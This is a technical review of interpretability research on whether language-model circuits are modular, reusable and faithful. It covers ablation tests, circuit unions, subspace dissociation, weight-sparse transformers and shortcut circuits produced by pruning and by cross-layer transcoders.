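Clustering the tasks by which circuits could perform them put the formal tasks in a group of their own. The grouping was stronger for circuits made of nodes or neurons than for those made of edges.

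These results are weak evidence for a module, because a circuit that recovers 11% of another formal task mostly fails at it. The experiment also keeps a circuit and ablates the rest, whereas a double dissociation requires removing the circuit from an otherwise intact model. The verb agreement circuit contains 0.71% of the model's edges on average. It might fail at recalling capitals because it lacks a few edges that the task requires, even if removing it from the full model would also ruin performance on that task.

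Here, too, the common parts were MLP blocks. Every MLP block in the model appeared in every circuit, and nearly all the edges common to all circuits ran from one MLP block to another, through the full depth of the model. Leaving out this "MLP backbone" cut the circuits to half their size or less. But the median overlap only fell from 0.11 to 0.10, so the circuits share more than the backbone.

### Modules for a kind of task

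More recent work on larger models has found much stronger evidence for modules, but for kinds of task rather than single tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, following the networks that neuroscientists distinguish in the brain. For each task, they ranked the MLP neurons by attribution patching and kept the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

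They then removed one task's neurons and tested the model on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The losses by domain were as follows:

| Domain of the removed neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
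| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Removing a domain's neurons harms performance in that domain and largely spares the others, so the table amounts to a set of double dissociations. The cleanest is between language and formal reasoning. The social result is the weakest and was not statistically significant. Models without the language neurons still reasoned well but made grammatical mistakes, while models without the physical reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in good English.

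The result is compatible with low specificity for individual circuits. Han and colleagues never tested how disabling a task's neurons affected that same task, so all the damage they measured within a domain was to other tasks. By that measure, a circuit for addition is partly a circuit for multiplication, logic and code. Li and Subramani's study showed the same effect on a small scale with the two ARC sets, whose neuron circuits overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, so each set lowered the other's specificity gap.

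The measured specificity also depends on how many neurons are removed. In Qwen 2.5 32B, removing the top 0.1% of neurons lowered scores within a domain 9 times as much as scores in other domains. With the top 5% removed, the ratio was only 2.6, and scores in other domains fell by 16.6 points.

The choice of replacement values affected the size of the effect more than its pattern. Han and colleagues normally used resample ablation, which takes replacement values from a version of the prompt with a different answer. In Qwen 2.5 32B, removing language neurons this way lowered performance on other language tasks by 19.6 points, compared with 6.2 using averages and 8.5 using zeros. Performance on tasks in other domains fell by less than a point with all three methods.

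They also ran the search on GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, and found a division between language and everything else but none between the three kinds of reasoning. The modules are therefore less likely to merely reflect vocabulary, such as words for objects in one domain and words for feelings in another, since GPT-2 represents those words too.

### What it means when circuits share parts

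If a component appears in every circuit, the search may have included it by mistake, it may perform a general-purpose step, or it may do little itself even though removing it badly disrupts the model.

The last possibility is the usual objection to zero ablation. Hanna and colleagues use it to criticise earlier claims to have located a language network by zeroing neurons and measuring the drop in performance. A few neurons in a language model have activations up to twenty times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding their values can severely degrade the model's performance. A method that selects neurons by the size of their activation will tend to pick these neurons, regardless of their function.

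But zero ablation does not explain the missing specificity in Li and Subramani's component circuits. When component outputs were replaced with their averages on the target task instead of zeros, the EAP-IG gap rose only from 0.7 to 1.6 points, and the accuracy losses under the two kinds of ablation were almost perfectly correlated (0.97). Mean ablation preserves whatever a component writes on every prompt, so the shared MLP blocks must also supply something that varies between prompts. Some doubt remains because replacing twenty or more blocks at once takes a model far from its normal states, whatever the replacement values.

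There is good evidence that GPT-2 small uses general-purpose steps. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) sorted the model's heads and MLP matrices by how many of twelve tasks used them in the same way. Nine attention heads in the first three layers counted as universal. Keeping only the part of the residual stream associated with these heads improved the logit difference on all twelve tasks. Doing the same with a set of six later units improved it only on IOI. Most of those six belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. On this evidence, a complete IOI circuit needs both the universal heads and the IOI-specific units, but only the IOI-specific units help explain how the model picks a name.

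Two circuits may also share a component only because the units are coarse. Two tasks can use different neurons in the same MLP block, and a search that can only keep or drop whole blocks will then include the block in both circuits. The large gaps for neuron circuits suggest that this happens often. The tasks do need those blocks, so the component circuits are not false, but they are too coarse to show how the tasks differ.

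To tell these cases apart, a researcher can repeat the test with smaller units, and can remove the shared core and the task-only parts separately. Ruling out general damage requires another control. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes this difficulty in a study that removed the parameters common to several languages. The model became so bad at predicting text that more specific effects were hard to detect. The paper proposes removing progressively more of the parts, and comparing the results with those of removing other parts until the model is equally bad at language overall. If losing the addition circuit harms addition more than equal damage elsewhere does, the circuit contributes something to addition that the rest of the model does not.

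## Testing whether circuits can be reused and combined, and in which units

Removing a circuit shows which tasks need it, but people usually expect a module to also do its job outside the task it was found on. Researchers test this by running one task with another task's circuit, or by joining two circuits and checking whether the result can do something that neither can do alone.

### Running one task with another task's circuit

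Hanna and colleagues compared tasks using cross-task faithfulness. To measure it, a researcher finds a circuit on task A, runs it on task B's prompts with the rest of the model ablated, and calculates the normalised faithfulness score from the outputs.

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) take the replacement values from B's own corrupted prompts, so only the list of edges comes from task A. For circuits of fixed size, they also divide the result by the score of B's own circuit. Like CircuitKIT's generalisation ratio, this ratio can be high even when both scores are poor.

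Size also affects the score, because a larger circuit is more likely to contain what another task needs. A high score is therefore better evidence of a common procedure if the transfer works in both directions and random circuits of the same size fail.

Kisako and colleagues used the score to study what makes circuits similar, in five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" resembled those for calculating the same expression written in words. Circuits for calculating an expression differed from those for spelling it out in words, although the input was the same. Arithmetic circuits did not work on language tasks, even when both required working out which parts of an expression or sentence belong together. Similarity therefore seems to depend more on the ability required than on the vocabulary. The spelling comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because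 the main experiments score only the first token of each answer, so a model spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" only has to begin with "two".

### Heads that two tasks share

An earlier paper, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), found reuse in GPT-2 medium between IOI and a colour task, although the two tasks have little wording in common. The colour prompts list three coloured objects and ask for the colour of one. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

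The circuits for IOI and the colour task contain 32 attention heads between them and share 25, an overlap of 0.78. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.04. In both tasks, duplicate token and induction heads find the repeated word, and mostly the same mover heads copy the answer. The middle step differs, with three inhibition heads reducing the mover heads' attention to the wrong name in IOI, and three other heads directing it to the object in question in the colour task. Blocking those three other heads' attention to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers had no effect.

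Li and Subramani object in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that earlier studies of reuse, including the one by Merullo and colleagues, don't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. Merullo and colleagues do report that the circuit for completing years in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit, which partly answers the objection.

Merullo and colleagues also tested reuse by intervention. The inhibition heads are active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. Adjusting four heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the IOI circuit raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, because the researchers used knowledge of one circuit to predict how to change behaviour on another task.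 The experiment shows how the mover heads respond to a good signal, but not that the model can produce that signal itself.

### Joining two circuits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, went further and combined circuits. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten ways of editing a string, six of which take a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
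| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The other four operations join two strings or delete one of them. For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues learned a mask over individual neuron activations and replaced the activations it removed with averages. In compiled models for four of the operations, the method recovered every neuron in the correct circuits.

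Most pairs of circuits had an overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, but did worse on other tasks than most circuits. Part of the overlap may come from the architecture. The circuits for single-string operations keep few of the decoder's feed-forward activations and many of those that read from the input, so even circuits with different functions would use the same parts of the model.

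Circuits mostly transferred in one direction. The repeat circuit copied correctly 90% of the time and the echo circuit 83%, while the copy circuit mostly failed at other operations. The copy circuit is the smallest, and most of it is contained in the others. The circuit that places the second string before the first did well on all four two-string operations, but it is the largest, with 39% of the activations.

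These scores depend heavily on which output tokens are scored. Mondorf and colleagues measured faithfulness as 1 minus a bounded variant of KL divergence. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap over the whole output, but 0.01 on the tokens where copy and swap give different answers. The whole-output score is higher because swap turns A B C D into D B C A, so copying the input gets the middle two tokens right. Researchers comparing related tasks should therefore score only the positions where the correct outputs differ.

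To combine two circuits, Mondorf and colleagues kept every unit that belonged to either. The union of the repeat and reverse circuits performed echo 78% of the time, although repeat alone managed 6% and reverse 0%. Another union gained some abilities and lost one entirely:

| Circuit | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% | 7% |
| Repeat | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
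| Both | 13% | 0% | 56% | 84% | 31% |

If circuits were modules that could simply be combined, the union would still be able to perform repeat. The union of the reverse and echo circuits performs echo only 6% of the time, even though it contains the complete echo circuit. The union of the repeat and reverse circuits, which doesn't contain the complete echo circuit, performs echo far more often.

The replacement values may explain some of this. Mondorf and colleagues replace everything outside a union with averages from the first circuit's task. Every prompt for that task contains the same instruction, such as "reverse", so the averages probably carry that instruction. In the union of reverse and echo, the echo units may therefore receive input that indicates "reverse". The same problem affects the cross-task scores, which also use averages from the circuit's own task. Using zeros instead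 would remove the problem, but the cross-task pattern among the single-string operations disappeared with zeros.

Tests of a union also need to control for its size, because adding enough units to any circuit eventually restores all the abilities of the full model. Two circuits that each keep 20% of the units, with an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.25, have a union that keeps 32%. Mondorf and colleagues compare each union only with its two parts. A fairer comparison would add as many random units to the first circuit as the second circuit does, drawn from the same layers and module types, or add units from the circuit for an unrelated task.

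A related experiment in *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how much the number of components copied can matter. Asiaee copied activations from a version of Pythia 1.4B fine-tuned on biomedical questions into the original model. The five top-ranked components recovered 94% of the improvement in the likelihood of the right answer. Five random components recovered 4%, but sixteen random components recovered 44%.

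A second useful comparison is between the union and a circuit of the same size found directly on the target task. When Rai and colleagues searched using a mix of addition and entity-binding prompts, they found one circuit that did both tasks and was no larger than the circuit for either task. Joining circuits that were found separately can therefore be a poor way to get one that does two tasks.

A researcher could also test unions on nested instructions, such as echoing a string and then reversing the result, since the model's training data included them. These would suit the test better than echo alone because they require both operations by definition. Echo doesn't obviously require reversing anything, although its extra last letter is the first letter that reverse would produce.

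### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

All these experiments treat heads or neurons as the parts that make up a module. But a network could keep two functions separate without giving either its own neurons. Suppose two neurons carry the signals a and b as

neuron 1 = a + b, neuron 2 = a − b

Removing either neuron damages both signals. But the sum of the two neurons' activations depends only on a, and their difference depends only on b. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees therefore separates the signals, so removing one doesn't damage the other.

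Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this idea into three nested tests. Each multiplies a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and splits the result into a part for function A, a part for function B and a remainder. The tests differ in what Q may do:

- Separate neurons: Q can only reorder the neurons, so each function must have its own.
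- Rotated subspaces: Q can rotate the axes, which stay at right angles.
- General linear subspaces: Q can be any invertible matrix within a limit on how much it distorts the space, so the axes can meet at other angles.

For example, if neuron 1 carries a and neuron 2 carries a + b, no rotation separates the two signals, but subtracting neuron 1 from neuron 2 isolates b.

Saha and colleagues then remove each part in turn and calculate a double dissociation index:

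index = smaller loss on the intended task − larger loss on the other task

Negative values count as zero. They applied this to ten recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. The networks see moving, coloured dots and report either the motion or the colour. With general linear subspaces, the average accuracies were:

| Part removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
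| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger unintended loss is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. It was close to zero for neurons and rotations. An index of 0.28 is higher than it may seem, because guessing gives 50% accuracy and no removal can be expected to lower accuracy by more than about 37 points. Indices for tasks with different chance levels are therefore not comparable.

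Another recurrent network learned eleven tasks at once. Saha and colleagues chose two with no obvious step in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. The results depended on the network's activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output:

| Activation function | Neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
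| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Removing the rotated and linear subspaces in the tanh network gives a double dissociation, but a researcher who removed only neurons would conclude that the network has no modules for these tasks. Similarly, a language model whose neuron or component circuits fail a specificity test could still have modules in such subspaces.

### What the language model results measure

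The abstract of Saha and colleagues' paper includes syntax and meaning in language models among the functions that separate "under subspace ablation". However, for these models the methods describe nearest-neighbour retrieval instead of ablation, and the discussion lists tests of behaviour as a next step.

The experiment covers GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. Saha and colleagues represented each sentence by its average activation in one layer, usually the second to last. They trained Q on 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence of the same grammatical form about something else. One part of the result had to place paraphrases close together, and the other had to do so for sentences of the same form. For 627 new sentences, they then checked which candidates lay nearest in each part. The syntax score is

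(matches found in the syntax part − matches found in the meaning part) / matches found in the syntax part

and the meaning score is the reverse. In GPT-2 XL, counting only the nearest neighbour, the scores were:

| Map | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered neurons | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

These scores are ratios, so they can be high even when retrieval is poor. For example, a syntax part that finds 2% of the matches scores 0.95 if the meaning part finds 0.1%.

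The larger problem is that retrieval can locate information without showing whether the model uses it. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion or colour signal well (R² of about 0.77), but removing one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The language model results therefore show only that a linear map can separate information about form from information about meaning. To show that the two parts are modules, researchers would have to remove each one during a run and find a double dissociation between errors of grammar and errors of meaning.

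### Finding a module or making one

A more flexible map can fit more patterns, including accidental ones. A linear map has 65,536 parameters for a 256-unit network and 2.56 million for GPT-2 XL, whose layers are 1,600 wide. For the eleven-task networks, some of the advantage of flexible maps also comes from Saha and colleagues' procedure. They started the linear map from the trained rotation and kept whichever version scored best on an estimate of the dissociation, so the linear map could not score worse than the rotation on that estimate.

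In the recurrent motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random control maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.0009, so flexibility alone doesn't produce a dissociation. Control maps trained on shuffled targets scored 0.010, so the training procedure doesn't produce one from arbitrary labels either.

Tasks that share their computation are another check, because a method that finds modules where none exist would separate them too. In the eleven-task networks, the index never exceeded 0.052 for comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, or for comparing them with and without a second set to ignore. This result also addresses the concern that a map could harm one task just by deleting its input signal. The overlapping tasks also have separate signals, so deleting one would have harmed one task and spared the other, but the maps couldn't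 separate them.

There is therefore good evidence that the linear maps find existing modules in the recurrent networks rather than create them. Saha and colleagues ran similar checks on an image model, but none of these controls covers the language models. The maps for those models do work on sentences from a different source than the training set, which is evidence against pure memorisation. Shuffling which sentences count as paraphrases would test the fitting procedure. Training the same maps on a language model with random weights would be more informative, because paraphrases often share words, and an average over tokens can preserve information about those words even in a model that has learned nothing.

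### Modules without chosen tasks

So far, someone has always chosen the tasks first. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead let an algorithm sort neurons and text samples into matching groups. They did this for three Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The objective multiplies two quantities:

score = average activation of neurons on samples in their own group × balance of group sizes

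The second factor prevents the algorithm from putting nearly everything into one group. The algorithm starts from a rough grouping and moves one neuron at a time to the group that gives the best score. It then does the same for the samples, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

The groups correspond to recognisable subjects, such as programming, mathematics and writing. With more groups, writing splits into creative, formal and professional writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier given only the average activity of 15 groups identified a sample's category 82% of the time, compared with 79% for groups from a standard clustering method.

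This shows that the groups carry information about the subject, but not that they are functional modules. The groups don't overlap because the method assigns every neuron to exactly one group. Neurons could also be active together because they respond to a subject's vocabulary. The main experiments don't include ablation. Removing the programming group and testing the model on both code and prose would show whether the model depends on that group. Han and colleagues ran this kind of test on neurons they had selected by task. Random groups of the same sizes would be a useful baseline for the classifier, since the published comparisons are all with other clustering methods.

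### Weight masks and sparse training

Learned weight masks were an early way to look for reusable parts. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber froze a trained network and learned a mask for each function that selected the weights it needed. They found that common networks tended not to reuse the same weights when a function occurred in a new place. But two masks that select different weights may describe the same mechanism, just as circuits with few edges in common can be interchangeable.

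In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) test whether a training penalty that pushes weights towards zero makes networks more modular. They trained small networks to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same two binary inputs. They then zeroed each weight in turn to see which of the five outputs changed, and scored each layer from 0, if the important weights matter equally to all five outputs, to 1, if each matters to only one. After training, the median score for the third hidden layer was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The first layer remained mostly shared across outputs.

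The researchers also kept only the weights most important for one rule. The network could still compute that rule but did worse on the others. The procedure partly guarantees this result, because each rule has its own output units. Weights leading to another rule's outputs can't affect the chosen rule, so the procedure always deletes them. The layer scores are better evidence of specialisation because they don't depend on that deletion.

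Finally, Shi, Ouyang and Qian combined the subnetworks without retraining to compute a(a + b) in two ways. In the first, they used the addition subnetwork to compute a + b, rounded its output to binary digits, and passed the result and a to the multiplication subnetwork. In the second, they computed a² and ab separately and then added them. With the stronger penalties, both methods were at least as accurate as the full network.

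Unlike the string-editing unions, this test uses a task that needs both parts by definition. But the researchers supplied the connections, so any two components that add and multiply correctly would pass, and so should the full network if called twice, once to add and once to multiply. The result shows that the subnetworks kept their abilities, but it doesn't show that the trained network combines them when it computes a(a + b) in a single pass. A more direct test would be to remove the weights specific to addition from the full network and measure the loss on a(a + b).

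## Checking whether the score rewards small size instead of explanation

A subnetwork that can do a task by itself may not be what the full model uses for that task. Most circuit searches look for the smallest circuit that reaches a given score, or the highest-scoring circuit of a given size, so they can select a small set of parts that gives the right answers only because the rest of the model is ablated.

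### How a small circuit can score perfectly for the wrong reason

Suppose five parts of a model contribute to the logit difference as follows:

| Part | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | +4 | +3 | −3 | −2 | +1 | 3 |

Part B alone has a logit difference of 3, the same as the full model, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit could return B with a score of 100%. But A contributes more than B, and removing A would make the model favour the wrong answer (3 − 4 = −1). B gets this score only because the contributions of the other four parts add up to zero, so ablating them all together leaves the logit difference unchanged.

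Such coincidences are easier to find in a larger graph because it has more combinations to choose from. In a real model, ablating one part also changes the inputs of the parts after it. A search can therefore select ablations that make the remaining parts compute something they never compute in the full model, in which case the circuit is a shortcut created by the search.

### Transformers trained to have few connections

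OpenAI researchers designed models in which small circuits should be easy to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), they trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others.

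The nodes in these models are much smaller than attention heads. A node is a single neuron, one channel of a head's query, key or value, or one block's read from or write to a single dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They found a circuit for each task by pruning:

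1. Give every node a switch that either keeps its activation or replaces it with its average over the training data.
2. Adjust the switches by gradient descent to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept.
3. Choose the number of nodes at which the loss just reaches a target, usually 0.15.
4. Rescale and shift the circuit's final logits to improve the fit.

The task loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%. The procedure does not compare the circuit's activations, or its other predictions, with those of the full model.

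Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits with the same task loss in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on that task. The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another records whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

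The best evidence that any of these circuits describes the full model comes from a list-closing task, where the model must write one bracket for a flat list and two for a nested one. In the circuit, which Gao and colleagues trimmed by hand, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If the full model works this way, a very long nested list should make it write one bracket instead of two, because the extra tokens dilute the average. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this error, both in the full model and in dense models of similar ability.

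They acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. In early experiments, circuits were much less robust when ablated nodes were set to random values from the training data than when they were set to averages. But they think mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because pushing a model into unusual states should hurt its performance much more often than help it.

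This argument is reasonable for an arbitrary ablation, but a search is designed to find the rare ablations that help. Gao and colleagues also tuned the pruning settings over 256 runs for each combination of model and task, which gave the procedure more chances to find them.

### A replication that found shortcuts

In the LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of IOI, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. The main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the first two tasks, and two of the three sparse models did on the third.

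Drori then changed the pronoun task so that its answers made no sense. The right answer after "when leo went to the woods," was "is", and after "when rita went to the woods," it was "when". Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with an average probability above 95%. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

The nonsense task needed three times as many nodes, so size carries some information about whether a circuit is real. But a researcher who finds a 30-node circuit for a new task can't tell from its size and loss whether the model had such a mechanism before pruning. Running a nonsense version of the same task gives a size to compare it with. Drori's version is a fairly gentle control because the answer still depends on the name's gender, which the model already represents, so the search only had to connect that information to the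 wrong words. The shuffled labels described earlier would be a harsher control.

The circuits for the real tasks had problems too. In the full model, the attention head used by one pronoun circuit attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so in the circuit the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Anyone reading the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, although the head in the full model does locate it.

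Mean ablation would not have prevented this. If every word has the same average key, the keys can't make the head attend to one word more than another. However, the string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues keeps the key that locates the quotation mark, so pruning doesn't always discard the attention pattern.

Some nodes also behaved differently in the circuit and the full model:

| Task | Node's activation in the circuit | Same node in the full model |
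|---|---|---|
| IOI | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| IOI | Shows the gender of the first name at the last word | Does not depend on the first name there |
| Question marks | Separates questions from statements | Does not separate them |

The first change may be harmless, since the node distinguishes male from female names either way and later nodes may depend only on that difference. The other two changes are more serious, because the circuit relies on information that these nodes don't carry in the full model.

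The last problem appeared on new prompts. The simplified IOI task uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender, which is the right rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On those sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been relying on the second rule.

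Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences. These circuits had learned the wrong rule, since merely losing some accuracy would have left them nearer to 0.5. Part of the fault lies with the pruning prompts, which couldn't distinguish the rules. Still, only one of the rules describes the model, and the score did not favor that rule.

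### Why normalisation favours small circuits

Layer normalisation may be part of the explanation. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating most of the model makes the residual stream smaller, so the division enlarges whatever is left.

Suppose the full model's final vector has a length of 20, with 4 units pointing towards the right answer. Dividing by the length turns those 4 units into 0.2. A circuit that keeps only 1 of the 4 units, in a vector of length 2, gets 0.5. The circuit has lost three quarters of the support for the right answer, but it favours that answer more strongly than the full model does.

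Drori tested this by freezing the normalisation, which means dividing the circuit's activations by the sizes recorded in the full model. In the example, the circuit would then get 1/20, or 0.05. As expected, circuits with frozen normalisation had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

It is less clear whether the circuits found with freezing were more faithful. Freezing improved performance on same-gender sentences in the model with a 3,072-dimensional residual stream but worsened it in the model with 1,024 dimensions. Drori found this surprising and suggests that luck in tuning may partly explain it, because all 100 runs for a given model and task shared one set of tuned pruning settings. Freezing removes one way for a small circuit to amplify a weak signal, but it doesn't stop the search from choosing parts that implement the wrong rule.

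Gao and colleagues end their procedure by rescaling the logits. This step can also exaggerate a signal, by turning a small preference for the right answer into a confident one, and they say it is unclear whether it is justified.

### What the replication leaves open

The closest thing to a reply is the first comment under Drori's post. The commenter refers to "our experiments" and may belong to the OpenAI team. They call the evidence of changed nodes and attention patterns "very crisp" and don't dispute it. They are surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, since their group generally found the opposite, and ask what would happen in models trained without layer normalisation.

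Drori didn't test OpenAI's circuits, which come from larger models and use a different kind of text and a different ablation. The bracket circuit correctly predicted a mistake by the full model, which a shortcut would be unlikely to do. But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand. The claim that sparse models have circuits a sixteenth the size is based on pruning for all the tasks, and the ratio might change if the pruning also had to preserve the mechanism. Drori proposes repeating the comparison under that condition.

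The damage from removing a circuit also doesn't show whether the circuit correctly explains the model's computation. Removing the value nodes in Drori's pronoun circuit would probably harm the full model, because these nodes carry the gender of the name. They would be necessary for the task even though the circuit misrepresents how the model uses them.

### An IOI circuit with three edges

The smallest IOI circuit reported so far may be another shortcut. It is the three-edge core that Chen and colleagues extracted from several larger circuits, and it forms a single chain:

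input → first MLP block → value input of head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero. When all other edges in GPT-2 small are set to zero, the model still picks the right name 86.7% of the time.

Chen and colleagues don't explain how three edges can do this, but the missing edges suggest an answer. The head receives no input to its query or keys, so it can't distinguish between positions and attends equally to every token so far. Unlike the name movers, it therefore can't select a name and can only add up what each token contributes through the value input.

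Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. If the head also does this when it attends to everything equally, it will lower each name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs:

change in a name's logit = −(number of occurrences × strength for that name) / number of tokens

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John occurs twice and Mary once. If the head suppresses each occurrence equally, John's logit falls twice as far as Mary's, so Mary's ends up higher regardless of the order of the names. The circuit would fail when the head suppresses each occurrence of Mary more than twice as strongly as each occurrence of John, which could account for some of its errors.

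In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to Mary and makes the right answer less likely. The three-edge circuit would then be getting the right answer from this head by removing the attention pattern that normally causes the head to lower that answer's probability.

This explanation is an inference, but it would be easy to test. If it is right, both names' logits should fall, John's more than Mary's. On a prompt that mentions each name twice, such as "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to", the circuit should do little better than chance. If Mary appears three times and John twice, it should usually predict John.

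Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude from the second row that no single edge is indispensable, but the results are hard to reconcile with a chain. Cutting the last edge stops the head from writing directly to the output, so the middle edge can matter only through the head's effect on the few components after it. Yet cutting both lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. It is also surprising that the model performs almost as well without the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which Hanna and colleagues found to be important for many tasks. The figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

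Their other argument is that searches on a single name order found accurate circuits without these edges. But with only one order, a circuit can succeed by using position alone, a shortcut that mixing the two orders prevents.

### Sparsity penalties that skip steps

Anthropic's attribution graphs favor small explanations even before anyone traces a circuit, because the network that supplies their features, called a transcoder, is trained to use only a few at a time. A per-layer transcoder treats each MLP block separately. In a cross-layer transcoder, the kind Anthropic uses, a feature that reads from one layer can also write to all later ones. This avoids repeating the same feature across layers, but it also lets an early feature supply a result that the model itself computes in several steps.

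*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy network with hand-set weights. The network takes four values, a, b, c and d, and checks whether both a ≠ b and c ≠ d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the network perfectly with eight working features, all in the first layer. These features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly, whereas cutting the connection between the layers of the real network destroys the answer. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network recovered the second step.

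The shortcut is cheap because of how the sparsity penalty counts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training these transcoders, adds up the following cost over all features:

cost = tanh(C × z × ‖W‖)

Here z is the feature's activation, C is a constant, and ‖W‖ is the Euclidean norm of the feature's output weights, concatenated across every layer it writes to. Tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1.

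If a feature writes to four layers with equal strength, ‖W‖ is only twice as large as for one layer, because the squared lengths add. If C × z × ‖W‖ is 1 for a single layer, writing to four layers raises the penalty from tanh(1), or 0.76, to tanh(2), or 0.96. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total penalty of 3.05. The penalty therefore favours doing as much as possible with features that are already active, mostly early ones.

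The evidence from real models is consistent with this but indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while a per-layer transcoder trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder made nearly all of its contribution to the model's top prediction, while the per-layer transcoder's contribution was spread evenly across its layers.

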